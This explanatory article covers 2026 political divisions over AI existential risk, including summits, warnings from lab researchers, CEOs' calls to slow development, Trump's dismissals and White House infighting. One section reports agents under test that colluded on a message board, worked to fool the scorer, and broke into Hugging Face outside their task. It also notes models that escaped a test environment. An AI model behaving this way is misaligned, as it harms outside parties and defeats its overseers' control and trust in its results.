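# Political Divisions over AI Risk: World Leaders, Parties and the Politics of Data Centres

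## What the dispute is about and how it reached heads of government

The political dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) risk is about whether the most capable AI systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and what governments should do if they could. Researchers have argued over the first question for decades. Presidents and prime ministers had to take a position in 2026, after AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers that summer and the heads of several leading AI companies said in September that development should slow down. US President Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax, while leaders from 20 countries asked for international control of the most capable models.

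People often confuse this question, especially in the United States, with whether to build a data centre in a given place. A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest new ones train and run AI models and use as much power as a city. A politician can answer either question without answering the other. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in July 2026 for a global system to govern AI and, at the same meeting, urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction. He had already signed an order in July 2025 to speed up environmental permits for data centres. The two men are far apart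 on how much control AI needs, but neither opposes building data centres, although Guterres wants a condition on how they are powered.

Conversely, a county official can refuse a data centre over noise, water or electricity bills without holding any view on extinction. Guggenheim (2026) noted in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building data centres, was entering the Democratic mainstream in July 2026. The warnings that put extinction in the headlines came two months later.

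### The argument for loss of control

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about the superintelligence that may follow them, which is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making a model's actions match what people intend. Much of the worry is about agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by running commands on a computer.

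The argument runs in four steps.

1. AI will come to outdo people at most intellectual work, perhaps soon, because it has begun to help build its own successors. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it is the main cause of a sharp acceleration since the summer of 2026, as Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
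2. Nobody writes a model's aims into it line by line. Developers train it and then test what comes out, so they cannot be sure what it will pursue in situations that the tests did not cover.
3. Almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, has more computers at its disposal and gets round the rules in its way. A capable system with a slightly wrong aim could therefore work against its operators without any malice.
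4. If such a system were much more capable than its operators, they could not stop it. It would not need a body. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, named manipulation through conversation, engineered viruses and cyberattacks as possible means, in an interview covered by NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

The main doubt is about the first step. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they do not think the field is heading for that kind of jump in capability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing sceptic, who rates catastrophe as much less likely than nuclear holocaust. It also cites the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which found that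 today's systems cannot make humanity lose control.

However, that finding covers only existing systems, and these keep changing. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the software tasks agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that speed, "not yet" is less reassuring than it was in 2023. But a fast doubling time is still a long way from superintelligence, and nobody has shown that the trend will continue that far.

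### From Bletchley to Paris and back

Governments first took up the argument together in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test such models.

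The tone had changed by the next big gathering in Europe, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the talk was of investment. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces this change. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Both countries then removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. That June, the leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not include the word "safety".

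Kraus attributes much of this to Trump's return to office, but fear of missing out was already influencing governments before the American election. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, when it had a promising AI company of its own, Mistral, to protect.

Alarm about AI risk returned unevenly in 2026. The heads of AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian in June, but the discussions centred on child safety, supply chains, the sharing of incident reports and infrastructure. In July, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. As late as midsummer, the pressure to address AI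 risk was still coming mostly from outside government.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and had access to more than a thousand transcripts.

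On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them tasks with no solution. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents found traces of one another in a software store they all shared, and one of them started a message board. Over the following days, roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

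Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the answer, so most of their work went into fooling the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ruined their own chances of passing to test something for the group. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the agents were looking more for clues to how the scorer worked than for the answers. About 700 agents took part. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in, although they realised that it was unethical and outside their task.

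The investigation covered mainly the week of 7 to 13 July and left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the investigators say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The incident is evidence mostly for the second and third steps of the argument above. Agents worked together for days to pursue a badly set goal past the limits their operators had drawn. This is not evidence of a drive for power or of hostility to people, since the goal was to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues do not describe systems that nobody could switch off. Amodei concedes that the incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worries about a more capable swarm that is just as misaligned, which he thinks could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

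At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its own models had also got out of a test environment and into real computer systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their tests (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), dated 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI described the agents' behaviour as a warning shot.

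### The warnings from laboratory staff

Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post reached more than 100 million views overnight. According to The Next Web, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, rather than fake, given the competitive pressure they face. He said researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

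Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his words in full. Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same answer that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. People who repeated the number rarely included that caveat.

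These figures are estimates rather than measurements, and they do not all refer to the same thing. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years. Amodei's, between 10% and 25%, is for a catastrophic outcome, which is a wider category. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave a figure of 70%, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of a dice roll with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The estimates do show that people with inside knowledge hold the fear sincerely enough to put their names to it.

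Critics doubted the companies' sincerity and suspected them of talking up their products to raise their valuations and to attract rules that only the largest firms could meet. The charge fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). A better objection is that insiders have been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembered hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

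### What the company heads asked for

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, it asked Washington to support joint work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to pace automated AI development. The petition did not call for a slowdown, though news reports often described it that way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

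On Saturday 12 September, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace now. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed his essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They did not all endorse the same thing. The positions below come from Amodei's essay and two news accounts, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India).

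| Who | Asked for or supported | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators working inside each company; common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies; an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments | No halt to training or technical progress |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress slower than it could be; the same evaluators at OpenAI | Progress will still be rapid |
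| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Amodei's call; competitors testing one another's models | Research itself unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan; a standards body, probably with industry funding, to test models | Details still to be worked through |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Deliberate pacing; evaluators inside companies | No control by a handful of companies |
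| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company making its own models safe | Against a coordinated slowdown |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Each company pacing itself | No new laws or regulations |

Nobody on this list asked for a moratorium on AI development. The only step Anthropic took on by itself was to admit evaluators, which lets outsiders check a slowdown but does not slow anything. David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, he would treat the calls as a bid to capture regulation or an election-season ploy. From a very different position, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the criticism of a commercial race but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons not to let the companies write the rules,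 but they are little evidence of whether the danger is real.

Amodei replies to Sacks that no company can take the second and third steps. Some agreements among competitors to limit their pace would be legally difficult without government support. Amodei also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment work, and Trump puts the American lead at about a year. If both are right, companies in democracies could slow down by about a year, the low end of what Amodei wants. A longer slowdown would require an agreement with Beijing, which only governments can make.

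In the week of Coxon's resignation, the European Commission called for global rules on AI, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late, Fortune (2026) reported. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

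## President Trump's arguments against an existential threat

On 22 September, the day after Finland and Norway launched their call, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any international scheme to control AI. By then he had been waving off the danger for almost three weeks, in interviews, by telephone and on social media. He has never set out his reasons in one place, but five arguments keep coming back:

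1. The people giving the warnings were wrong about climate change.
2. Losing the race to China is the larger danger.
3. Existing law, the Justice Department and a capable president are enough.
4. AI brings too much wealth to slow down.
5. International rules are a "globalist scheme".

### From "no concerns" to "phony threats"

In an interview that the British channel GB News showed on 3 September, Bev Turner asked Trump whether AI might one day turn on humanity. Standart's Bulgarian account, *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект*, reports that he said people would always have some little device to stop it. As he left Dallas on 10 September, he told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction. According to Constantin, he worried instead that failing to "win AI" would leave the United States in a very bad position.

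On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump phoned Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and the audience listened for about five minutes. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and soon afterwards, "The whole thing is a hoax." International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk* describes the call and Trump's posts around that time on Truth Social, his own network. In one post, he called opposition to AI and data centres "a SICK conspiracy" that helps China.

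The UN speech followed on 22 September and lasted just under 38 minutes, according to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*, an unofficial record. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes the passage in which Trump granted that every new technology "brings challenges". He then said that those giving the warnings were the "very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

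At the end of the month, Trump broke off a session with reporters when one began to challenge the word "hoax", Wilkins reported in *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (2026). He did not back down in an interview that Time published on 1 October, in which he spoke of "phony threats". Asked who was behind them, he blamed people with "Trump derangement syndrome" and said he did not know whether that included Amodei, who had dined with him that Sunday, according to Ya Libnan's *5 takeaways from Trump’s combative Time interview* (2026).

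When Trump calls AI doom a hoax, he accuses the people who warn about it of deliberate deception. He has given no evidence that they are insincere, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, gave up shares in Anthropic to warn about AI. Trump has also tended to answer an easier claim than the one they make. HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* points out that his posts dwelt on robots marching to "get rid of us all", whereas Amodei worries about software that takes over the internet. Trump's five arguments deserve more attention than the word "hoax", because each of them could be right even if the warnings are sincere.

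### The comparison with climate change

The argument from climate change is strongest when it is about track records. If experts and officials predicted one catastrophe that never came, and wanted international control as the remedy, their next prediction deserves less trust. Some of the same people do warn about both climate change and AI. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) notes that UN Secretary-General Guterres has named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality as existential threats.

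However, the UN's scientists did not make the forecast that Trump describes. Borenstein traces Trump's remark to a 2018 UN report, in which scientists warned that long-term warming could pass 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, the limit governments had agreed to aim for, in 12 years. They wrote that extreme weather would become more dangerous, but not that everyone would die. They also wrote that cutting pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths over the following 82 years.

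Twelve years from 2018 is 2030, so the real date has not arrived, and newer studies expect the breach within the next few years. Trump also told the UN that campaigners had switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because the planet was cooling. US government measurements show that it has warmed by 0.45°C in the past 12 years. The record of these forecasters is, if anything, a reason to trust them.

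Most of the people warning about AI did not come from climate research. Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon made their names building AI.

Huang offered a better version of the argument on stage that Monday. "Whistle-blowing is fine," he said, but predictions of this kind are "not grounded in science". Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has an interest in the answer, but his criticism of the numbers is fair. Climate scientists had physical models and more than a century of temperature records to check them against, whereas Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement. AI forecasters have much less evidence than climate scientists had, so the comparison with climate change does expose a weakness in the case for extinction, though not the one Trump has in mind. This weakness is a reason to distrust precise odds, but not to put the risk at zero, because a confident forecast of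 safety has no better basis.

### The race with China

Trump's most serious argument is that China will build the most capable AI whether or not the United States does. If American companies slow down alone, the danger of losing control remains, and a dictatorship reaches the strongest systems first. "So if we don't have it, China's gonna have it," he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November, as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns*. This argument does not require the risk to be small, so someone who believed Hubinger's 10% could accept it, provided that an American slowdown would not lower the figure by much.

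Trump said at the UN, "Whoever wins AI, wins." This assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Coming first protects a country from a rival who might misuse powerful AI, but not from a system that nobody can control, which would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his use of the word "hoax", because the more power he credits AI with, the harder it is to see why it could not be dangerous. The two positions are consistent if AI stays an obedient tool however capable it becomes, but his opponents doubt exactly that, and he has given no reason to believe it.

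Much then depends on the size of the American lead. In November Trump still put it at about a year, calling China "one year behind us, which is amazing", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). One of his supporters, in RedState's *Trump* (2026), measures the lead by the number of data centres, with 376 in China and at least 4,767 in the United States. That count doesn't measure the quality of either country's models.

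A one-year lead may leave American companies time for more testing. Suppose they all tested each new model for two extra months before releasing it, while continuing their research. Their lead in released models would shrink from twelve months to ten, then stay there, because the delay does not add up from one model to the next. If they slowed the research itself, the lead would keep shrinking every month and eventually run out.

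A lead of this size therefore allows time for testing, but not for a long halt by one side alone. The case for speed is strongest if AI soon starts to improve itself so quickly that a few months decide the race, but an untested system would also be most dangerous during those months.

Trump told CBS that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position". By his own estimate of the American lead, two months of testing would not come close to doing that.

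### The Justice Department and a capable president

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Guterres had made AI risk into "a science-fiction movie" and Trump had made it into "a nonissue". He thinks the interesting debate is about which mechanisms actually keep powerful autonomous systems under control. Trump has offered one mechanism, law enforcement. "I have a DOJ, I have an FBI," he told Time, meaning the Department of Justice and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. He had gone further on Truth Social, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post reproduced in Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*.

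This argument has some merit. A new law takes years to pass and may be out of date when it arrives, while a president can call a company today. Trump described one such call to CBS. He said that somebody had reported the head of a big AI company for doing "something bad with AI", and that the government told the executive to get ready for jail and to kiss his wife good night. The executive then "totally changed everything", according to Trump. The government has also used its power publicly. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model, which it did without any new law.

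The story about the telephone call is weak evidence, though. Trump did not name the executive, the company or the offence. SMARTmania's Czech article *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the story and that no legal proceedings have come to light.

Even if the account of the call is entirely true, it shows the limits of threatening people with prison. The threat worked because someone had told the government and there was a person to threaten. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Fear of prison may usefully make executives more careful in advance, but prosecutors cannot deter a model, and punishment would be useless after extinction.

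A capable president is also only a temporary safeguard, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and his successor could be less capable. The safeguard depends on the president's own judgement, so it offers little protection if he misjudges the danger. Trump has called the risk a hoax. He has also claimed that only his "own morality" and "own mind" limit his authority, as WVIA's *Trump heads to the U.N. looking for wins after a rough week* (2026) notes.

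An order Trump signed in December 2025 also weakens the appeal to existing law, because it sends the Justice Department to court against state AI laws, including California's. Lautier concludes in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that the only guardrails Trump doesn't mind are those that nobody has written yet. That is a little unfair, because the same order asked for a single federal law to replace the state ones. But until Congress passes one, the department meant to enforce existing law is also trying to remove some of it. The White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, does not make up for this, because it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it.

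Trump seems to think that existing institutions need an addition. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" under an "AI Czar", which would work within the "existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns* found no date for the force's creation and no indication of which department it would belong to.

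### The wealth that a slowdown would cost

Trump was arguing for AI's benefits before the dispute over extinction began. In April he told Newsmax (2026) that AI would help find cures for diseases and bring "tremendous numbers of jobs". He said each factory might need fewer people, but there would be many more factories. On the call to Huang he described data centres as "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". When he announced the AI Force, he suggested that AI could eventually make up as much as 25% of the American economy, though he did not explain the figure.

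The strongest version of this argument is that if AI will find cures, every year of delay will lead to deaths that those cures would have prevented. People who want a slower pace have to take those deaths into account.

Even so, this is an argument against slowing down, and it doesn't show whether the danger is real. A delay would postpone AI's benefits, whereas extinction would end them. Suppose that the benefits would last for 300 years, and that an extra year of safety work lowered the chance of losing them all by one percentage point. The year of waiting would save, on average, about three years' worth of benefits. It would be worthwhile even if the risk were much lower than Hubinger estimates. But this calculation is weak in assuming that a year's delay would lower the risk at all. If developers did nothing useful with the year, or if a Chinese company used it to take the lead, the delay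 would sacrifice a great deal for nothing. The wealth argument thus depends heavily on the argument about China.

Trump also changes the subject from AI to data centres. On the telephone he went straight from "it's all a hoax" to how great data centres are. He told Time that he would like to have them in his county, though not necessarily next to his house, and that if Americans did not build them, "they'll be built someplace else". His points about data centres may all be true, but whether to build them is a separate question from whether AI is an existential threat.

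### International rules as a "globalist scheme"

In his UN speech, Trump objected to foreign control of AI as part of a general hostility to international authority. He also promised to oppose global taxes, rejected the idea of a global government and called on every member of the International Criminal Court to leave it.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave the Security Council a more careful version the next day. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, he argued that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, and pointed to existing US work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that a country could train a model in secret far more easily than it could hide a missile base, and that an agreement only one side obeyed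 would leave that side worse off.

That is a serious objection to a badly designed treaty, and it makes verification the central question for any international rules. The phrase "globalist scheme" does not address that question, and it misdescribes who is asking for rules. The Call for Control came from the leaders of national governments. Roytburg points out that on the day after Trump's speech, two American company heads, Altman and Amodei, were due to brief the Security Council and ask for nearly the opposite of what Trump wanted.

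Trump's view of China makes his refusal harder to defend. If the problem is that China "has no guardrails", an agreement with Beijing might create some, but faster American development will not. When Ross Douthat, who interviewed him for CBS, objected that a totalitarian state is itself a kind of guardrail, Trump agreed that whatever President Xi Jinping says goes. A leader with that much power over his country's companies could at least carry out a deal, though the Americans would need a way to verify that he had.

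### Trump's concessions and Bessent's milder version

Trump has usually added a word of caution when dismissing the danger. He told GB News that AI had some negatives, which people would fix. He told Huang that "we have to be a little bit careful" and do things "prudently", but that this did not mean stopping an industry. At the UN he called AI amazing and again said that "we have to be careful", but also promised to "encourage it, not rein it in".

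He went furthest in the CBS interview, which CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) dates to the Friday after the midterm elections, in which his party lost both houses of Congress. Douthat asked whether the race with China made the risk worth taking or whether Trump thought the risk was not real. Trump replied that it was "not nearly as real as they talk" and that it "can be managed". He said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. His position had softened in less than eight weeks, since he now described a risk to be managed rather than a hoax. It is hard to judge how far it had softened, because he did not name a specific danger or a rule that he would support.

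Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already made a similar argument in more detail in an interview with Axios the week Trump signed the accord. According to an Arabic account of the interview on the Egyptian site El Balad, Bessent called the warnings of existential risk exaggerated and unhelpful. He said that preparing for different scenarios was necessary, but that raising fears without offering solutions was not responsible leadership. He also said that company heads who wanted a slowdown should slow down, that the laboratories should take responsibility for their own systems, and that the United States could not let China overtake it.

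This has the same weakness as David Sacks's earlier dare to Anthropic and OpenAI, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors. Restraint by American companies also wouldn't address Bessent's own worry, which he described to Axios, that Chinese models with 80% or 90% of the American models' capability could spread around the world without safeguards.

As a partial answer, Bessent also wants the United States and China to set up a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, so that both governments can respond before a problem spreads. His talks with China had covered AI agents that escape control, as well as cyberattacks and biological threats from non-state groups. Trump's Treasury Secretary was therefore discussing with Beijing one of the threats that Trump called phony. Vice President Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing" in Paris in 2025 was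 closer in tone to Trump than to Bessent.

### The order renaming AI "super intelligence"

On 19 September Trump asked his followers on social media to choose a better name for AI. The options were "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). Trump dropped "supreme" the next day because it was losing, which he blamed on its association with the Supreme Court. At the UN on 22 September he announced "super intelligence", which had not been an option. The word "artificial", he said, "makes it sound fake, and it is not fake".

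A week later he signed an executive order, a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints it in full. Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, policy papers, public communications and websites as far as the law permits, and they must not acknowledge the old term. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

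The order does not change which technologies the law covers either, because it defines "super intelligence" the way a federal statute already defines AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, so it includes programs that are not superintelligent in the usual sense, such as one that recommends films. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress could put it into the statutes.

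The White House presents "super intelligence" as a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a fact sheet saying that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of today's technology, whereas "artificial" suggests imitation. Elon Musk pledged in October to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. The RedState writer who praised the speech thought that people would probably not adopt the new name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, compares the order to Trump's earlier renamings of a gulf and a lake. Mondaq's legal analysis treats the change mainly as a nuisance, warning that the terms in federal documents may no longer match those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance rules.

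An opinion article in Talking Points Memo takes a more worried view, arguing that the new name makes the danger seem normal, speeds up the race with China and weakens the warnings. The claim about the race is the least convincing, because the rivalry was well under way before the name changed. The claim about the warnings is stronger, because safety researchers have for years used "superintelligence" for a future threshold that might be fatal to cross. If the government applies the word to every chatbot, "superintelligence is coming" no longer sounds alarming. But the change could also work against Trump, because people who already distrust AI may find "super intelligence" more frightening than the old name.

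Few people outside the administration have adopted Trump's new term so far. The leaders who spoke after him at the UN kept saying "artificial intelligence". Trump told Time that Xi had agreed to the term, according to the Azerbaijani agency Report's *Трамп* (2026), but Trump is the only source for this. In October he declared that anyone who refused to use the name was "THE ENEMY!" SMARTmania noted that he said "AI" several times himself in the CBS interview a few weeks later.

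## How the White House makes its AI policy

Since the spring of 2026, President Trump's administration has done more about AI risk than his speeches suggest. A week after promising the UN that he would not rein in AI, he signed a document in which six companies agreed to monitor the "alignment" of their models and to stop them from hacking. Officials also wrote a scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, used export controls against an American AI company and drafted an order to create a regulator. Nearly all of this was about cyberattacks rather than human extinction, and Trump weakened or dropped much of it when it reached him.

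### From deregulation to the Mythos alarm

On the first day of his second term, Trump scrapped President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government, as Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* recounts. In July 2025 he barred federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases", and in December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, told NOTUS that the White House had rejected the idea of worrying about AI safety. A former federal official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that the administration had taken office opposing "guardrails" and later had no better word for the testing it wanted.

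The White House wanted AI models tested because of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The company says Mythos can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large financial firms to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The industry and other White House officials resisted.

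Mythos raised fears that criminals or foreign governments would use such a model to attack banks and hospitals. A president who thinks that robots will never take over can still worry about such attacks, so his aides could work on AI security for months while he dismissed the larger danger of extinction.

### The advisers and their interests

The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* describes a Politico report from May that divided Trump's advisers into three camps. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March and still advises Trump, wanted as little regulation as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, feared that hostile countries would exploit weak rules. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent took a middle position and wanted companies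 to show new models to the government voluntarily. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, sought a version of this that industry could accept.

By September the division was simpler, with Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross pressing Trump for more scrutiny and Sacks arguing for less. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk supported Sacks. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* says that Wiles and Bessent had been meeting other worried officials almost daily for months.

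The officials who wanted more scrutiny also quarrelled among themselves. In June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A White House spokeswoman replied that the two men were working closely together. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, were also rivals. Lutnick's department controls exports and runs the government's AI testing centre, whereas Kratsios's office has few powers of its own. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described the two offices competing for influence even while they hosted foreign ministers together. The White House called that story "fake news".

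Much of what is known about the camps comes from a Wall Street Journal article of 17 September, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The Journal did not name its sources, and officials who have lost an argument have a motive to describe the winner unkindly. Politico, Bloomberg and WIRED also relied on unnamed officials, so their accounts may agree partly because the same people talked to several reporters. The results are much better documented than the conversations, since the June order and the White House Accord are public, a draft of the May order leaked, and Trump told reporters why he had not signed it.

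Sacks's investments are also disputed. The White House gave him ethics waivers, and he sold some holdings but kept more than 400 investments with links to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). An ethics expert criticised the arrangement. Sacks's spokeswoman had told the New York Times in November 2025 that he had no conflict of interest, had followed the rules and had taken a job that cost him money. The White House responded that he had dealt with potential conflicts and that his experience was valuable. The waivers are a good answer to the charge that he broke the rules, but a weaker one to the worry that his holdings influence his advice. However, plenty of people without such holdings give the same advice.

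Company heads have given large sums too. Musk spent at least $250 million on Trump's 2024 campaign. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, as The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* reports. But donors do not always get what they want. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and Trump still rejected it.

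### The order that Trump scrapped in May

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. The White House had invited the leaders of five companies the day before, and some executives were already flying to Washington when it cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a call that Sacks made to the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it. Wiles told others the same thing, according to Mint, which carried the opening of the Journal's article. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order until he began to raise concerns the night before.

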